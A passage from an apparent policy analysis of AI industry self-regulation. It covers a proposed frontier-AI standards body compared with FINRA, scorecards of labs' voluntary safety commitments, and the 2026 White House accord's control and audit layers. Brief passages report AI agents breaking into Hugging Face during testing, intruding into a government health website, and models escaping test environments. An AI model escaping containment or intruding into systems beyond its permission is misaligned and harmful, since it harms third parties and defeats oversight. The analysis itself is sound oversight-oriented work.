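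All six directors work for companies that would have to pay for a stricter standard, so none of them has a reason to ask whether one is needed. They chose to concentrate on weapons and cyber attacks. These are serious risks, but the focus leaves out jobs, discrimination and most harm to individual users. Outsiders cannot see the warnings that members share, so they cannot ask why a member took, for example, three months to act on one.

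The Forum could keep its sharing channel closed and still give outsiders some board votes, because directors who approve a budget and a research plan don't need to read the jailbreaks shared there. A few cleared outside experts could also inspect the channel and report on whether members used it.

### From Hassabis's essay to a private plan

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a new US body for frontier AI. It would be funded mostly by industry and would test models before release under government oversight. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), his model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers, rather than a new federal agency.

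Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted something similar. Stan reported that their plan stalled because too few people in the Trump administration backed a draft executive order. According to 李's retelling in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the work stopped after public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, the chief executives of Meta and the chip company Nvidia. White House officials then told the three labs to reach agreement within the industry before the government became involved.

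OpenAI's statement of 15 September is still the strongest public evidence that the plan exists. People who spoke to The Information said the talks had started before Dario Amodei called that month for labs to coordinate on testing and auditing (*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*).

Most of the details come from one later article, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, whose sources were also unnamed. Those sources said the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The other accounts below retell that article, so they do not independently confirm it.

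The authority would do four things, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*:

- support outside organisations that test models before release;
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- define what labs' voluntary commitments should mean in practice;
- set qualifications for independent auditors.

The third could be the most useful. In its safety framework, for example, Google DeepMind promises outside testing "where required or appropriate". A shared standard could replace that phrase with a minimum number of testing days, a required level of access and a right to publish the results.

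The working group had not agreed on whether the authority should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group thought the center lacked the resources to do it thoroughly.

The group had considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, for chief executive. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on a list for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano. Some of the candidates had not been formally approached, and some may no longer have been in contention. Christiano knows the subject as well as almost anyone, but he is a director of the OpenAI Foundation, so he would need to stand aside from decisions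 about OpenAI.

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the authority had launched, and no published charter, budget or list of members. The companies in the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. That deadline will probably pass before the authority can say which auditors are qualified, which is one of its tasks.

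### The FINRA comparison, step by step

FINRA is a private organisation, but its power comes from law. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers' associations to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator, and FINRA's predecessor did so the following year. The AI companies are trying to build the organisation first, without knowing whether a law will follow.

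| Step | FINRA | The planned authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | By law, nearly all brokers that deal with the public must join | Undecided, and no law would make a lab join |
| Rules | The SEC approves most important rules after public comment | The authority would write its own standards, without government approval |
| Inspection | FINRA examines firms and can demand documents and testimony | It would support outside testers and set auditors' qualifications; its own testing is undecided |
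| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion, and bans on individuals | None announced |
| Appeal | To an internal council, then the SEC, then a federal court | None announced |

So the authority has a partial version of inspection and none of the other four. The companies may add some of them before the launch. They could do so by contract, with members agreeing in advance to admit inspectors, pay fines and accept an arbitrator's decision.

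Compulsory membership is the one feature of FINRA that the planned AI authority cannot copy, and FINRA's penalties depend on it. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer do business with the public, so it will usually pay a fine to avoid expulsion. A lab that left the AI authority could keep selling its models. Leaving might embarrass the lab, but that would matter less to a company that had already decided to ignore a safety standard.

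Private rules can be enforced in other ways. Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard require shops that take cards to meet common security rules, and can penalise the banks of shops that don't comply. Large customers, insurers or cloud providers could similarly refuse to deal with a lab that lacked the authority's approval. This might work quite well for labs that sell mainly to businesses, but it would do little about models that a company uses only internally or whose weights anyone can download.

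Government approval of the rules protects the public in another way, because a broker-written rule that favored brokers at their customers' expense would have to survive public comment and SEC review. FINRA's bylaws also require more board members from outside the industry than from within it. Neither protection appears in the accounts of the AI plan.

The right to appeal FINRA's decisions to the SEC protects firms. In November 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court found that Alpine was likely to show that a private body could not expel a firm without government supervision. If Congress made the AI authority's decisions binding, it would probably have to have a government agency oversee the authority.

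FINRA is a useful model, but it has had serious failures. It and its predecessor inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, partly because the fraudulent business was outside their authority. An AI body that looked only at finished products could similarly miss dangerous behavior during testing, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### A cartel?

Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, says the plan amounts to a cartel. In a cartel, competitors agree to limit competition, usually by fixing prices or restricting supply. Members of a safety body could do this without mentioning prices. If they agreed that every new model must wait three months for testing, none would have to fear a rival releasing first, and customers would wait longer for better products. The leading developers could also choose tests that suited their own models or were too expensive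 for smaller developers.

The plan's limited scope gives supporters a partial answer. Meta and many developers of open models, which people can download and modify, would probably be outside the first round of assessments, according to 李, so they would not immediately face new costs. But the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. By then the three founders would have written the tests and decided which models count as frontier. Some people in the industry told The Information that, for this reason, the authority could become a barrier to entry.

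Cohere signed the Paris call of November 2026, as did OpenAI and Anthropic. BetaKit reported that the signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards. Cohere therefore does not oppose common standards as such, and the dispute is largely about who writes them. The founders could resolve much of it by giving smaller developers votes, publishing drafts for comment and basing costs on a developer's size. If they refused, the charge would be much more convincing.

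### Meta's objection

Zuckerberg has argued that labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026) by the London law firm Fladgate. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra somewhat supports his argument, since no standards body told it to withhold the model.

The reply to Zuckerberg is that the same incentives did not prevent earlier failures. Fladgate reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed in September that models had escaped from test environments. A lab pays for better containment itself, but much of the harm from an escape falls on others, such as Hugging Face. Zuckerberg's argument works best for flaws that customers would notice and punish.

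Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord, so it has accepted some cooperation. It seems to object to a body with more authority, although the reports that it helped stop the executive order rely on unnamed sources. If Meta stayed out of such a body, the other labs would have a familiar reason to weaken their standards, because one large competitor would not be following them.

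### Competition law

Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that labs could coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that people could see this as "moat digging", a way for leading companies to keep newcomers out.

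US courts have dealt with a similar problem in finance. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for cutting outside brokers' telephone lines to its members without a hearing, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's decision. In 1975 the Court allowed the exchange to fix commissions, which would normally be illegal, because the SEC supervised them. Government oversight therefore gives a self-regulator some legal protection. The AI companies dropped that oversight from their plan, which may let them start sooner but with more legal risk.

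Supporters can point out that much safety work needs no exemption. The Forum says its threat-sharing system complies with competition law, and companies in many industries write technical standards together. A 2004 US law limits the damages a standards body can face if it notifies the government and has open procedures, balanced interests and a right of appeal. Agreeing on a testing method or incident form would probably be fairly safe legally. An exemption would matter for agreements to delay releases or refuse to deal with a rival, which would be much riskier. Limiting an exemption to named safety measures, with an expiry date and a regulator who could end it early, could address Ferguson's worry.

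### The case for binding rules

Other critics think that any private body is too weak. According to Stan, Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, which does not necessarily solve the problem. The remark is somewhat persuasive because three of the Forum's four founders are now planning another organisation with overlapping aims.

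Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would instead make safety and security protections compulsory for frontier AI companies operating in the country, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman. Companies would have to maintain security controls, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and publish safety frameworks. A new regulator could impose "significant penalties". The announcement came after an OpenAI agent intruded into a government health website, an incident that the government said OpenAI had disclosed inadequately.

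Much of this resembles what the three labs want their authority to do, but a company could not avoid it by declining to join. The supporters' best reply is that the companies could begin testing to a common standard within months, whereas Australia has not published a draft law, a starting date or the threshold at which a model would be covered. The companies also understand the systems better than a new regulator would.

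That is a good argument for starting the authority, but not for relying on it alone. A regulator could later adopt the authority's technical standards, change those that favour the founders, and penalise labs that don't comply. The plan would then have much of the government backing that Hassabis proposed in July.

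## Promises to governments: what companies pledged and what they kept

Companies had already promised much of what Australia now wants to require. Since 2023, most large AI developers have told at least one government that they will test their models, protect them from theft and report on their risks. None of these promises included a penalty for breaking them, and the earliest had no system for checking whether companies kept them. Researchers have tried to check, mostly using documents the companies publish.

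### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect.

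The July version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so the promises did not apply to a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies. The table gives the average score for each commitment.

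| Subject | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Sharing information | Exchange information on risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights, including from insiders | 17% or 23% |
| Reports from outsiders | Offer rewards to people who find flaws | 34% |
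| Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or records of origin for sound and pictures | 92% |
| Public reports | Describe what models can do, their limits and their safety tests | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | Study bias, privacy and other harms, and protect children | 55% |
| Public benefits | Use AI on problems such as disease and climate change, and support education | 35% |

OpenAI had the highest total, 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

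The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. The White House wrote the commitments mainly for the large developers that belong to the Forum, and several of the other companies hardly train models, so the gap doesn't show that joining the Forum made companies more careful.

### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording. A company got a point for a question if documents it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that the answer was yes. Press reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

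The commitment on sharing information, for example, was scored on four questions, one of which was whether the company belonged to a forum for developing shared safety standards. All 16 companies got that point because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because each had signed an agreement giving the institute access to its models. Apple got only the consortium point, so it scored 25% on this commitment.

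Some high scores mean little. Companies that made no audio or image models got full credit for marking AI content. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%, which is still the best result for any commitment. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when something else the company did worked against them. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it works with two child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

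The paper gives two different averages for security, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results section. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which gets zero for security in one part of the paper and full marks in another. Security was the worst result either way, and at most six of the 16 companies scored above zero.

This result is also the hardest to judge from public evidence. A company would score zero if it guarded its weights extremely well but said nothing, to avoid helping thieves. It could also get full marks for publishing an excellent policy that its staff ignored. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the first problem, and point out that the companies had promised to publish reports for only one of the eight commitments. But at least one company had publicly satisfied each of the security questions, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

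The scores also can't show whether a promise changed what a company did. Every company got the point for describing what its models can do, something it would want to tell customers anyway. To measure the effect of the commitments, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before July 2023 and what it had planned to do next.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be specific, fit each company's role in the industry, and require regular public reports that outsiders can verify. They praised Anthropic for publishing a page that lists its promises and what it has done about each one. Other companies could do the same with little effort, although Anthropic decides what goes on its page.

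### Seoul, and the missing frameworks

Companies made more specific promises at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen signed at first: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. They included Chinese and Emirati developers as well as American and European ones. Four more joined later, according to METR.

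*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024) required each company to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each had to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain what it would do if a model reached one. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risk below its threshold. The companies agreed to be open about how they carried this out, unless openness would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit.

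At least one of these promises is easy to check because it required a document by a deadline. A March 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed seven signatories that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. The other 11 of the 20 signatories had published frameworks, though xAI's was still a draft.

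By December 2025 Nvidia had also published a safety framework, bringing the total to 12, according to METR. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight companies that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese signatories. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no full framework in mid-2026, more than a year after the deadline. No government is known to have acted on the broken promises.

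In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared the 12 safety frameworks that AI companies had published with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers acknowledge that low scores are natural in a young field, but a company that adopted the best practices already in use among its competitors would have scored 54%. They also found the wording so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

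### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google published its framework on time, but the following year critics accused it of breaking other parts of the Seoul commitments. TIME reported the complaint and Google's response.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model, and calls the release experimental |
| Within days | Google opens the model to everyone who uses its free Gemini app |
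| 16 April | Google publishes a model card with a short section on safety |
| 28 April | Google adds detailed results from tests for dangerous capabilities |
| 29 August | Sixty British parliamentarians publish an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promises |

PauseAI UK, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories came from several parties and included Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for children's safety online, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary. They said that releasing the model without details of its safety tests set a dangerous precedent, and asked Google to commit to a timetable for publishing such reports. They also complained that Google had mentioned outside testers without saying whether the British government's AI Security Institute was one of them.

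Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gone through rigorous safety checks. It named several outside testers and said the institute had received the model only after its release. In April, a Google manager had said that the company tests experimental models before release and publishes a model card when they are ready for full launch.

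The wording of the Seoul commitments helps Google on timing. Companies promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations, but the commitments do not require them to do so before release or by any other date. Companies should also consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate", which does not clearly oblige them to give a government the model before release.

Google's defence is weaker if the promise is judged by its purpose. People can use a safety report to decide whether to rely on a new model, and a report published a month after the release is much less useful for that. Calling the release experimental would have been reasonable if it had gone to a small group of testers, but not when it went into an app with hundreds of millions of users. The signatories had also promised to explain how governments and other outsiders were involved in assessing risks.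 Google didn't explain the British institute's role until five months after the release, when a journalist asked. Google probably didn't break any rule definite enough to enforce, but it fell well short of what the governments in Seoul had said they were getting.

Four large developers agreed at the UK's summit in November 2023 to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report described in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

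### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices in general, so a company can do badly without having broken a promise. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published this fourth edition in July.

Staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

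| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

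The reviewers' main finding on promises was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if a model became too dangerous. All four had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy such a model. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

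The experts could weigh things that yes-or-no questions miss, such as whether a test was any good. But the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts behind a C agreed or were deeply divided. Two of the 37 indicators also reflect the institute's own interests, since companies do better if they answer its survey and if they endorse an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. Those two indicators are unlikely to explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, but they could matter when comparing companies as close as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

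OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment, partly because of its extensive testing. Weeks after the cutoff for evidence, its agents broke into Hugging Face during one of those tests. From public evidence, the reviewers could learn what OpenAI tested for, but they had much less chance of learning how safely it ran the tests.

### The White House accord of 2026

The incidents that summer led to a new set of promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document describing four layers of control. It included no dates, but officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, which SpaceX, xAI's parent, attended. The table draws on a legal analysis published by Mondaq and on the White House statement reported by CNA.

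| Layer | Its job | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers and unauthorised access to other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form it by 31 December |
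| External auditor | Independently assess the controls and monitoring | Hire one by 31 December |
| Independent board committee | Oversee both sets of reports and make sure problems are dealt with | "Aim" to meet and review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

Banks and listed companies already use this arrangement of internal checks, outside audit and board oversight, which keeps managers from being the only judges of their own controls. For instance, an auditor might have asked OpenAI why its monitoring did not cover every test in which a model could use tools.

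The companies will hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check, which is an odd order. The board committees are due to review compliance by the day those standards take effect, so they will have little evidence to consider in their first reviews. The early dates may still help get people into their roles. The second round of reviews will be a better test, but the White House statement as reported gives no date for it.

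According to Mondaq, the accord does not define an independent auditor, specify what the auditor must test or require anyone to publish the results. Each company chooses and pays its own auditor. A company could say it had complied whether it gave the auditor months of access to its training systems or asked for a short review of its written policies. Some companies may also have to change little. Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee, and the OpenAI Foundation has one that can halt a release.

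The accord is a partial improvement on the 2023 commitments, judged by the three recommendations that Wang and colleagues made in 2025. It sets dates and names concrete steps, which the earlier commitments mostly lacked. But it makes the same demands of Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as of OpenAI, and it still gives the public no way to verify the answers. The signatories accept that it may not be enough. The document says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time, and Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start".

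### Evaluators inside the labs, and the Paris call

Two weeks before the accord, Dario Amodei had proposed closer inspection. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to letting in outside evaluators whether or not other companies did. Sam Altman said he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators.

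An embedded evaluator could notice problems that an auditor on a short visit would miss, such as a training run without proper monitoring, in time to stop them. But embedded evaluators may come to depend on the goodwill of the people they work beside. They would be in a stronger position, and easier to distinguish from consultants, if someone other than the lab paid them and they could take a warning to the board or a regulator without the lab's permission.

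Amodei's commitment on evaluators is worth more than the offers to pause that several labs made earlier in the year, because Anthropic can keep it without other companies acting too. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive all expressed support for being able to slow or pause development. But each offer depended on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify, and none specified what would start or end a pause or who would decide, so a lab could make such an offer in good faith and never have to act on it.

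In November, Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain backed the Paris call for AI safety and security, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Besides commitments on testing and shutdowns, the companies agreed to disclose their frontier models' capabilities, limitations and risks, according to BetaKit. Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments did not join, though they still can.

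Several of these promises repeat earlier ones. Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, but by June 2026 it had not produced a full one. A government that wanted the Paris call to work better could start by asking each signatory to list its earlier commitments and show evidence that it has kept them.

### Could a regulator punish a broken promise?

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. Londono argued in an article for the Cato Institute that it might still have some legal force, because the companies made their commitments in public and the FTC could punish a lab that broke them.

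US law forbids companies to deceive consumers. To prove deception, the FTC normally has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead people acting reasonably and that it mattered to their decisions, such as whether to buy a product. The commission has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies, although no law had required those policies to promise so much.

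How well this would work for the accord depends on the promise. If a lab announced on 31 December that it had hired an external auditor when it had not, that would be a false statement of fact, and the FTC would have a good case if business customers relied on it. If the lab had hired an auditor who spent two days reading its policies, the FTC would have to argue that reasonable people expected more, and the accord offers no standard to cite. The case would be weaker still if the lab's board committee failed to meet by 31 January, because the companies only said they would aim for that date. The FTC might have to show that the lab never meant to try.

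The penalties are also slow. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek large fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises in 2012, and seven years later it paid $5 billion for breaking it.

It is also uncertain whether the FTC would act. It has shown some interest, as it is already investigating several labs. But when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

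Londono worries about the opposite danger, that officials would have too much freedom to act. The accord does not specify who decides whether a lab's controls are "robust", whether a good audit protects it from legal action, or whether the punishment would be a fine or a ban on selling its models. An administration could use terms this vague to punish a company it disliked and ignore the same conduct by one it favoured. Clearer standards would reduce both problems.

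Relying on deception law also gives companies a reason to promise less. A lab that publishes a detailed safety framework gives the FTC many more statements to test than one that publishes nothing, so lawyers at a careful company might replace "will" with "may" throughout its policies. Deception law would punish dishonesty, which is worth doing, but it could not make any company safe.

People who suffer harm can sue without relying on a company's promise. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face break-in, under a state law against computer intrusion. According to Duball, the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. If the courts agree, labs would have a strong financial reason to contain their models, whatever pledges they had signed. But lawsuits normally come after the damage, and they work poorly for disasters too large for any company to pay for.

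Some of the promises are now law. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. California can penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own published framework, and requires a public report when a new frontier model is released, which would settle much of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. But California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. New York's law will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and Illinois will require independent audits. Australia also plans compulsory rules, but Piper Alderman notes that the government has not decided how far to protect companies from having their own reports used against them. Without some protection, labs have a reason not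 to report near misses.
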